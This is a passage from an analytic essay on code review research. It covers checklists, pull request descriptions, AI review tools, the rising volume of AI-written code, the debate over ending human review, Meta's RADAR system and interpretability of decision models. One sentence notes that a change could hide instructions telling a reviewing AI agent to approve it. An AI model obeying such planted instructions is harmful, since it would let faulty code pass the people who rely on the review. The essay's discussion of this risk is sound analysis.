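Two of the checklist's seven questions concerned the planted problems, but the checklist added nothing to detection of the logged password and only seven percentage points to detection of the weak scrambling, a difference that could easily be chance. Because every group with a checklist had also been told to think about security, the study can't show how a checklist would affect reviewers without that instruction. Part of a checklist's value may be that it tells people what to think about, which a single sentence can do more simply.

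Most earlier experiments on checklists concern formal inspections, and Braz and colleagues report that the results conflict. In one, undergraduates with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms as those who read however they liked. Three others, two of them on software requirements documents, found no significant difference.

A strategy that prescribes the order of steps may also fit poorly with how good reviewers work. In the observations reported in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), reviewers whom colleagues had recommended as especially good used opportunistic strategies to understand and judge a change. Having to finish a list of steps first may hinder a reviewer who wants to follow a suspicion from one file into another.

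### What the author writes

The author of a change can guide the reviewer through the pull request description. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) compares the descriptions of 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects with the advice in 22 guides. Just over half of the descriptions stated the purpose of the change, and a similar share explained the code. Only 16% said what kind of feedback the author wanted, and 6% suggested an order for reading the files, although Fregnan and colleagues' results suggest that the order can matter.

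Most of these elements had a negligible association with how a review went. Pull requests whose descriptions explained the code had 12% to 20% higher odds of acceptance. Those that asked for a particular kind of feedback drew more comments, took slightly longer to close and had 64% to 72% higher odds of acceptance. If 70% of pull requests would otherwise be accepted, odds that much higher would raise the share to about 80%.

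The researchers did not plant defects or count those reviewers found, so the study provides little evidence about detection. Acceptance is a poor substitute, because a persuasive description could also help get a faulty change accepted. Authors who ask for specific feedback may simply be more careful or more involved in the project. The data are from 2019 or earlier. In the accompanying survey, 60% of developers rated descriptions as very or extremely important. They valued them for understanding the change and recording why it was made, which are good reasons to write one even if it doesn't help anyone find a bug.

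### Starting from an AI tool's comments

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports on 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs by 29 people, all but one of them working developers. The researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 programs. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that no longer matched the code, and the rest were functional errors.

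For a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. For another third, they started from a review that GPT-4 had written, which they could change or add to. For the last third, they started from a list of every planted issue. The researchers had written this list but presented it as a tool's output, to simulate a perfect tool.

| | No tool | GPT-4 review | Perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
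| Issues of any kind reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time, average minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The GPT-4 reviews already identified 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had found half of the remaining issues, matching their rate when working alone, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached only 50%. Either GPT-4 listed the issues they would have found anyway, or having its list made them search less. Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation. The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor, and GPT-4 missed serious ones, including a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

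The line counts support their explanation up to a point. Each review covered about as many lines with the tool as without it, but developers who started from GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same places. This matters most for a team that assigns two reviewers to a change, because the second adds little if both follow the same list. However, the researchers recorded only where developers commented, so a developer may have read an unflagged line carefully and had nothing to say about it.

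The tool didn't save time even when its list was perfect, because the developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence were too small to rule out chance. With 24 reviews in each condition, the estimate for detection is also imprecise, and the odds of finding a given issue could plausibly have halved or doubled.

The perfect list best shows what better tools could do. Developers kept nearly all of its comments, so a tool's value depends heavily on how many real problems it identifies. They also kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, including many minor ones.

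### Stronger models, and who reads first

Tools have improved a great deal since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent in February 2026 named the bug in its first five comments 47.7% of the time. By July the best agent did so 71.9% of the time, for about three dollars a review.

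The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people found before and after acceptance, so the human reviewers' 50% catch rate doesn't measure how well people review. The agent's results on each half are more informative, since it caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had found and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the reviewers and the agent caught 82.1% of the bugs, which is the reviewers' 50% plus 64.2% of the other half.

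That total is a calculation that assumes reviewers would still find everything they found without the agent. If they only checked the agent's comments, the total would be at most 71.9%. The reviewers' own reading therefore adds about ten percentage points, which a team could lose if its reviewers behave like those in Tufano and colleagues' study. The benchmark also doesn't penalize mistaken comments. The best agent made about six comments per review, and a person would have to check them all.

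Human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs. Agents did worse on larger changes, as people do, and on bugs that aren't visible from the changed lines alone. They also did much worse on code from two large company repositories, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the project.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found much less overlap. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of 447 improvements that human reviewers suggested, although about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. That study counted all kinds of quality suggestions, which reasonable reviewers often disagree about, while Yang and colleagues counted only confirmed bugs.

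Developers don't necessarily want to read the code before seeing an AI review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two versions of an AI assistant at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One offered a full review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the full review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. However, the trial measured preference, and the full review is more likely to narrow their search.

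Review speed is also a poor guide to how much reviewers find. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI tool wrote a fix for each review comment. Reviewers who could see these fixes spent 5.5% longer on the change because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them only to the change's author. In Newman and colleagues' survey, people who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with their reviews.

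Tufano and colleagues advise teams to show automated comments only after the reviewer has finished a first pass. Their experiment didn't test that order, so the advice is an inference from what happened when the comments came first. They expect reviewing in that order to reveal more problems but not to save time.

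## What the limits mean for human review of AI-written programs

The size limits in earlier sections date from a time when people wrote all the code. AI tools now write much of it, faster than anyone can read it. Whether the limits still help depends first on how much of the new code people have time to review.

### How much one reviewer can read in a week

The median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a range that rests on the thin evidence described in the section on review size, that comes to between 1,200 and 4,000 lines. If everyone on a team both writes and reviews, and one colleague reads each change, developers have to read as many lines as they submit, on average. Each person can therefore submit an average of at most 1,200 to 4,000 lines a week before some code goes unread. If every change needs two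 reviewers, the limit halves.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set no spending limit on AI coding tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling within a year the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

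If every pull request had the median size, each developer's output would have risen from about 170 lines a week to about 620, which is half of the lower end of the ceiling. The true figure must be higher, because a few very large changes pull the average well above the median. If the average were five times the median, each developer would submit about 3,100 lines a week, which would take nearly eight hours to read at 400 lines an hour and more than fifteen at 200.

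Growth at Meta was similar. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that significant lines per change landed by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer produced about three times as many lines as a year earlier. A reviewer who used to spend three hours a week would need more than nine to read the same share at the same speed. The proportion of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

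These figures suggest that a team with spare review time could use it up within a year or so, and that whether it does probably depends on the very large changes. They don't show that reading everything is impossible everywhere.

### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues ran their survey in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 developers at the same company, most of whom had heavy review loads. The first column of figures in the table gives the share of respondents who encounter each problem at least half the time. The other two columns show how respondents who had worked at the company or elsewhere before AI-written code compared that period with the period since.

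| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

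About 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who find review a burden may have been more likely to reply. The comparisons also depend on people's memories of the past. But far more respondents said that descriptions had improved than said they had worsened, so they were not just complaining about everything.

Of the respondents, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. People who had used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty than others, perhaps because long queues drive reviewers to try it. If so, we can't tell from this comparison whether they would have been worse off without the tool. Most respondents thought that AI had made their own reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but the queue can still grow if code arrives faster than they can review it.

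### What one company stopped reading

He and colleagues used records rather than people's recollections. Company-wide, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers wrote something on about 39% of pull requests at the start of the period and about 21% at the end.

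The percentages don't show how much more code there was, so the next table applies them to the volumes. This assumes that the starting shares and the starting volume describe the same months.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
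| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on rose about as much as the number of reviewers. The amount of code grew much faster, and the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. Approval without a comment is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read a good change carefully and had nothing to add, or may have approved it after ten seconds.

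The company's code did not visibly get worse. Programmers sometimes undo a faulty change with a new pull request, called a revert, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but a revert happens only if somebody notices the problem soon and would rather undo the change than repair it. If the library's new cap undercharges members and a programmer eventually corrects one line, that correction is not counted as a revert.

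The researchers also found that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers' bug-fix pull requests had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, while all pull requests had grown to 1.8 times. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects, which AI makes easier, or new ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to open a new-feature pull request in the same repository as a bug fix. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had no data on which files the fixes touched, so a fix may have been unrelated to the change before it.

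### Who reviews AI-written code in public projects

Code in public repositories gets far less human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI coding agents (programs that can edit files, run tests and submit changes on their own) in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI agents, and 16% had at least one comment from a person.

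In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people commented on human-written ones about as rarely as on AI-written ones (30.8% and 30.1%). But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues could not see silent approvals, so they counted a pull request that someone read and accepted without comment as unreviewed.

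Some of these changes got no review after submission. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, analysed the same 33,596 pull requests by agent. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it was 0.02 hours, just over a minute, and 83% were merged. For GitHub Copilot, the median was 13 hours and 43% were merged. A minute is too short to read a change of any size properly. The developer who ran Codex may or may not have read the code before submitting it, and the public record doesn't show which.

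Two longer-running studies disagree about the trend. One of them, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found that more than half of the merged AI-written pull requests in its sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of the AI-written cases, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. AI-written code gets at least as much independent review as other code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider either choice defensible and conclude that counts like these cannot settle the question.

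In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests during 2025. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think reviewers grew used to AI-written code and checked it less.

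They admit that the agents may have improved, and they had no measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more often but still inspect as closely, whereas these reviewers also wrote fewer comments. I don't think fewer comments show that reviewers inspected less closely, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to object to. To separate better code from less careful review, someone would have to plant the same defects in early and late pull requests and see whether experienced reviewers still caught them.

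### What is different about code that no person wrote

A reviewer who doesn't understand a human-written change can ask its author what it is for, but the person who submitted AI-written code may not know. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors now answer such questions with "AI just did this and I left it like that."

Suppose the library asks a coding agent to cap fines at 10, and gets this:

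```
def total_fine(days_late_per_book):
    # Fines are capped at 10
    total = sum(0.50 * max(days - 3, 0) for days in days_late_per_book)
    return min(total, 10)
```

The function is short, the names are clear and the comment matches the request. The tests, one for a single book 5 days late and one for a single book 30 days late, both pass. But the library wanted a cap for each book, and the agent capped the member's total. Two books, each 30 days late, should cost 20, but the function returns 10, the same wrong answer as the much less tidy code in the first section.

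Nothing in the four lines is wrong by itself. To see the defect, a reviewer has to know what the library meant, and the person who typed the request may never have thought about members with two late books. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably contain the same misreading. A human programmer could make this mistake too, but would be more likely to know the library's rules or to ask.

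Tidy code used to be some evidence of a careful programmer, because careless programmers often left careless-looking code. Reviewers also gave less scrutiny to colleagues whose code normally worked. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that now "every PR needs to have the exact same scrutiny", because the reviewer can't tell how much the colleague contributed. The survey fits this account, since respondents reported more code that was subtly incorrect but no clear change in how often code broke the project's conventions of style and structure. The interview and survey answers are impressions, however, and nobody has yet measured whether the appearance of AI-written code predicts its defects less well than the appearance of human-written code.

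Reviewing such code also seems to take more discussion. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that the code had more problems, or only that an agent replies immediately, however many comments it gets. Only 6,519 of the conversations, about 2%, involved a person reviewing AI-written code.

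Much of what a reviewer contributes comes from outside the change. In one example from *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), an agent edited documentation in the Phoenix project, and a reviewer pointed out that people more often use a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag used a program to match names in review comments against the rest of the project, and found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on AI-written pull requests named existing code outside the change. That is an undercount, because the program misses comments that refer to code without naming it, such as "we already have something for this".

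The odds that a review comment referred to outside code were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. If 5% of comments refer to outside code in a project with 100 files, about 6.6% would in a project with 1,000. Most of the increase was between small and medium-sized projects. Pull requests by people showed nearly the same pattern, so the need for outside knowledge is not specific to AI-written code. This need limits what a size budget can do, because a reviewer can read a 60-line change that duplicates an existing function in a minute but may need years of familiarity with the project to know to reject it.

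### The case for ending line-by-line human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He says human reviewers were never good at finding deep logical errors, and AI-written code makes the problem worse. The code looks right and passes its tests, so reviewers who lack time for a thorough check approve it. Mandatory review then delays changes and provides only the appearance of safety. As agents write code faster, the review queue grows and approvals become less meaningful.

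An agent can read the whole file, its history and the tests as well as the changed lines. It can also run the program, try a repair and test the result, at any hour. Monperrus would allow a merge only after the code passes tests, security scans and review by several independent agents, which must agree and can each answer "I don't know". Developers would spend the time saved on stating requirements precisely. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

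Some companies go further and prohibit human review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The library's cap shows the appeal of the idea. Suppose someone had written down, before any code existed, that a member with two books, each 30 days late, owes 20. The agent's function would immediately fail a test based on that sentence, without anyone having to read the code. The same test would also check the rule after every later rewrite, whereas a reviewer's careful reading covers only the version they read.

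### The case for a person who answers for every change

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. The respondents mostly wanted evidence that a person took responsibility for the change. They would review AI-written code if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, checks beyond the automatic tests, a contributor who replied to questions and someone to look after it once merged. Without these, a contributor can produce in minutes a change that the maintainer didn't ask for and needs hours to understand. The researchers call the maintainer's unpaid work "reviewability debt".

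Some projects require human involvement in AI contributions. Rahman and colleagues report that other researchers found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. About 78% of those policies allowed AI contributions, and 74% required human involvement. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a security organisation, require human review of every pull request.

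Review also keeps people informed about their own software. One interviewee was reluctant to automate it fully because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". A team that stops reading code may do well for a year and then face a failure that no one on the team understands well enough to fix. Tests and approval by a second agent do not guard against that.

### How each case stands up

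Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports that agents try to resolve. It tests whether an agent can fix a problem someone has described, whereas a reviewer starts without a description. The benchmark of past pull requests in the previous section is closer to a reviewer's job. The best agent there caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a strong reason to run an agent on every change. It is a weaker reason to stop human review, because the human reviewers also found bugs that the agent missed.

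Requiring several agents to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. The best agent in that benchmark missed about 28% of the bugs. If a second agent missed 28% independently, the two together would miss about 8%, but if both missed the same bugs, the second would add nothing. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work, so independent review is not yet the usual practice. Monperrus recognises the risk of shared mistakes, and also that someone could hide instructions in a change telling the reviewing agent to approve it, an attack for which no complete defence exists.

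In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. The adopted agent suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human suggestions did. The data end in November 2025, before agents became much better at finding bugs in 2026, so the adoption rate for their suggestions may have risen since.

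The best field evidence for dropping human review comes from Meta's RADAR system. Each change first has to qualify by its source. Then a statistical model scores the risk that it will cause a production incident, an AI reviewer checks what the code does, and the usual automatic tests run. The AI reviewer must classify every part of the change as a safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. By the time of the paper describing it, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Its changes caused a fiftieth as many production incidents as other changes, and programmers reverted them a third as often.

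Adams and colleagues conclude that automation on this scale need not compromise safety. But RADAR accepts changes because they look harmless, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. In the researchers' example, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about thirteen times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone has reviewed either. The incident figures show that Meta can pick out safe changes. Meta could measure what human review would add by sending a random portion of the eligible changes to people and comparing the results.

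Meta is also more cautious than its totals suggest. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is in the lowest-risk 5%. The limit is the lowest-risk 50% for some kinds of AI-written change with a clean record. An automated source must have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and the system stops any source that later causes one.

Requiring human approval also has a weakness, because a rule can't make the reviewer pay attention. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests had a human approval but no human comment, and an interviewee told Newman and colleagues that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". If Yu and colleagues are right about habituation, a reviewer's approval will mean less as they see more AI-written code. Even willing reviewers miss many defects, as the experiment with planted defects in the section on review size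 showed.

Approving code does not make it correct, but it can make someone responsible for explaining it and repairing it later. The person who submitted the code is better placed to do that than a colleague who glanced at it. A team could require whoever submits AI-written code to explain every part of it, and let the amount of independent reading depend on the risk. This would give Rahman and colleagues' respondents most of what they asked for.

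The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk and regulated changes, and the survey respondents asked for evidence and ownership more than for a second person to check each line. They still disagree about routine changes, and about how well anyone can tell in advance which changes are routine. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course in which agents do most of the inspection, while people supervise them and make the decisions at fixed points. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement. Its main danger is probably the one seen in the experiment with GPT-4 reviews, where developers who started from the model's list mostly commented on the same places in the code.

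### What a budget can ration

A reviewer who spends eight hours a week reading 300 lines an hour covers 2,400 lines. If the team sends that reviewer 6,000 lines a week, 3,600 will go unread, with or without a review policy.

| What the team limits | What the reviewer reads | What stays unread |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per pull request | Smaller changes, one after another | The same 3,600 lines, now in separate pull requests |
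| Files per pull request | Fewer files at a time | Any files over the weekly total, and links between files in different pull requests |
| Hours per reviewer | Whatever arrives first | A queue that grows by 3,600 lines a week |
| Risk | The changes most likely to do harm | Changes that look harmless, including some that aren't |

A cap on lines still has some use because it makes authors divide their work, and they may have to understand an AI-written change before they can divide it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests above a certain size or complexity, and 11% of respondents ranked it among the two most helpful measures. If everyone who ranked it that highly had used or seen it, about three in five of the respondents familiar with the rule put it in their top two. By the same calculation, an expectation that authors review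 their own changes before submitting them did about as well, and more teams had it. Both measures shift work to the author but don't give the reviewer more time.

Farrag's results point to a weakness in limiting the number of changed files. The reviewer may need to know about a file outside the change, and the limit doesn't help with that.

Limiting hours is the most transparent of the four options because it shows the shortage, but it is also the hardest to keep to when a manager has promised twice the output. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how deeply, alongside any output target, and decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review.

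Reviewers can catch more faults in the same reading time by reading the riskiest changes first, if the risk score is reasonably accurate. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, of which 10 would cause an incident, and its reviewers can read 100. If they choose at random, they will read one of the ten on average. With a score as good as the one in Meta's illustration, they will read six. At the detection rates in the experiment with planted defects (35% to 59%), they would catch two to four of those six. The other four of the ten would go unread because their risk scores were too low.

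Size would be a poor substitute for such a score. The agent's version of the library's fine is four lines long, so a team that accepted small changes without reading them would accept that one too.

A team can estimate how much its risk score misses by using some of its review time to read a random sample of the changes it would otherwise skip. If reviewers read 60 of these and find no serious defect, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty has a serious defect its reviewers would recognise. If reviewers recognise only half of the serious defects they read, the upper limit for all serious defects is nearer one in ten. Sixty changes of the median size at He and colleagues' company come to about 3,700 lines, which take about twelve hours to read at 300 lines an hour. A team of six could do this in a month if each person read for half an hour a week.

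## What the evidence implies for reading a model's logic

A machine-learning model is a program whose rules a computer worked out from examples. A library could train one on past loans to predict which books will come back late. Most models in wide use are far too large to read, but some can be written as a list of rules, a points score, a short program or a decision tree, in which the answer to each yes-or-no question leads to the next question. These forms look like code, so a tool that scores functions for complexity can score them too, but the scores may not help someone who has to check the model.

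### Seven tests, written two ways

In the functions below, the letters a to g stand for the answers to seven questions about a library loan, such as "has this member returned more than three books late?". The numbers 1 to 8 are the model's predictions, which could be eight levels of risk.

```
def as_list(a, b, c, d, e, f, g):
    if a:
        return 1
    elif b:
        return 2
    elif c:
        return 3
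    elif d:
        return 4
    elif e:
        return 5
    elif f:
        return 6
    elif g:
        return 7
    else:
        return 8

def as_tree(a, b, c, d, e, f, g):
    if a:
        if b:
            if c:
                return 1
            else:
                return 2
        else:
            if d:
                return 3
            else:
                return 4
    else:
        if e:
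            if f:
                return 5
            else:
                return 6
        else:
            if g:
                return 7
            else:
                return 8
```

Each function has seven decision points, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 8. Their Cognitive Complexity scores differ because that metric adds points for nesting. The list gets one point for the `if`, one for each of the six `elif` lines and one for the `else`, a total of 8. In the tree, the outermost `if` scores 1, the next two score 2 each and the innermost four score 3 each. With one point for each of the seven `else` lines, the total is 24. Only the tree exceeds SonarSource's default limit of 15.

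A reader checking a single loan would probably disagree with that ranking. If every answer is "no", they have to go through all seven tests in the list to reach prediction 8, but only a, e and g in the tree. No loan takes more than three tests in the tree.

| | Rule list | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Tests needed to check one case | 1 to 7 | 3 |
| Average, if all eight predictions are equally common | 4.4 | 3 |
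| Different tests needed to check the whole model | 7 | 7 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 8 | 8 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 8 | 24 |

The average number of tests depends on the loans. If 80% of them match the first rule and the rest are spread evenly over the other predictions, the list takes 1.8 tests on average, fewer than the tree.

A reader has to read all of either version to check the whole model. In the list, the line that returns 7 applies only when the first six answers are "no", so a reader can't judge it without the earlier lines. In the tree, a reader can check everything under `if a` without looking at e, f or g.

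The tree's score also depends on its syntax. Python programmers usually shorten an `else` that contains only another `if` to `elif`. Doing this throughout the tree lowers its Cognitive Complexity from 24 to 15, just within the limit, without changing the questions or their order.

### Following one case and judging the whole

A study of classification trees supports the distinction between reading a model's logic for one case and reading the whole model. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested 69 researchers, university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia on trees with 3 to 11 outcomes. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal and reptile, and 52 participants answered all 98 questions.

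The distance a person had to go down the tree to answer a question had the strongest effect of anything the researchers measured. When people classified a single animal, a longer path significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of outcomes mattered less there, but more when people had to find an unusual property of a class, such as birds that can't fly, which meant scanning most of the tree. People classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time, but answered only 72.8% of the questions about unusual properties correctly. On those harder questions, data mining experts scored 89% and students 64%.

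People also rated the difficulty of 11 whole trees. The ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of outcomes and 0.57 with depth. The list and the tree above both have eight outcomes. If the result extends to rule lists, people would find the two about equally hard as wholes and the tree easier for most single cases. Neither judgment matches the three-to-one difference between their Cognitive Complexity scores.

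Presentation may matter more than either metric. When people compared two versions of a tree on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a diagram to indented plain text by an average of 2.31, the largest preference in the study. They preferred meaningful names to random ones by 1.54. Each comparison collected opinions about only one pair of trees, and nobody measured whether people made fewer mistakes with the diagram. Still, nested code looks much like the plain-text version, so drawing the tree is worth trying before rewriting the code to meet a tool's limits.

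### Counting the steps

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared decision trees with models built from arithmetic. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried properly. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A neural network repeats a similar calculation in layers.

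The participants first worked out the model's answer for one set of inputs. Then they saw one input change slightly and had to give the new answer, without space to redo the calculation. Guessing would get half of each set of questions right.

| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
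| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. Unlike cyclomatic complexity, this count can vary from case to case. Every test in a tree takes three operations, and reaching the end takes two more, so a path of five tests takes 17 and a path of ten takes 32. The seven-test tree above takes 11 operations for any loan, and the list takes between 5 and 23, depending on the loan.

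People took longer on models with more operations, for all three kinds of model. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased only for trees, perhaps because the other two kinds covered a narrower range of counts. Some people spent more than half an hour on one neural network, and people consistently failed on the largest networks. The researchers suggest that readers may struggle above about 100 operations, but only the neural networks in the study were that large. A tree reaches 100 operations only after about 33 tests in a row, so the same count can involve very different work. The figure of 100 therefore may not apply to other kinds of model.

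People followed trees correctly far more often in Piltaver and colleagues' study (about 98%) than in Slack and colleagues' (77%). Piltaver and colleagues used familiar animals and people who mostly knew about computing, while Slack and colleagues recruited members of the public and used invented data with inputs labelled by letters. Earlier experiments on code would lead one to expect this gap, since names and the reader's background made large differences there too.

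### Which additions slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied one kind of complexity at a time. Their participants used rules to recommend meals or medicines to invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. A rule might be "if it is rainy, and the alien is grumpy or calm, choose dairy or vegetables". The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a model would learn.

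New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules used more than once, slowed answers the most. Each extra concept added about six seconds to an answer, while each extra line of rules added about one second. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no reliable effect.

People took about 13 seconds longer in the medical version and 8 seconds longer in the recipe version when a concept had its own name and definition than when its conditions were written out wherever they applied. The same delay from moving between a call and its body appeared when students read short Java programs with extracted methods. However, names had little chance to help in this experiment because every answer required using every concept.

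None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy came first and speed second, and the researchers kept only 367 of 900 people, dropping most of the others for failing practice questions. Those who remained may simply have taken longer when the rules got harder. In the pooled experiments on Cognitive Complexity, people also took longer but made hardly any more mistakes.

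People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a recommendation would still be right after one fact changed than to give a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Somebody checking a model needs to ask this kind of question, for example whether a loan would still count as risky if the member had one fewer late return.

### Scoring programs without readers

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied policies, the strategies a computer learns by trial and reward, for example in a game. They trained a simpler model to imitate each policy (a step called distillation) and wrote the results out as plain Python. Then they measured how long each program took to run on one case and how many bytes it occupied.

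Running time is a proxy for the work of following a single decision, and size is a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. The two measures ranked trees and neural networks differently. They also rank the tree and the list differently in the seven-test example, where the tree takes fewer steps for most loans but has 23 lines to the list's 17.

The 2026 paper *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* builds on this work. The researchers cut branches from trees that imitate learned policies and used the number of outcomes as a third measure of size. Some pruning did not reduce performance, but too much did. They concluded that only controlled studies with users can show whether a smaller tree is easier to understand. Similarly, limits on code metrics were set decades before they were tested with readers.

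### Small circuits inside neural networks

Neural networks are especially hard to read because their logic consists of a vast number of weights that nobody wrote. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make that logic small enough to read. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

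They then took 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed parts of the network until they had the smallest set of parts that could still do it, which they call a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

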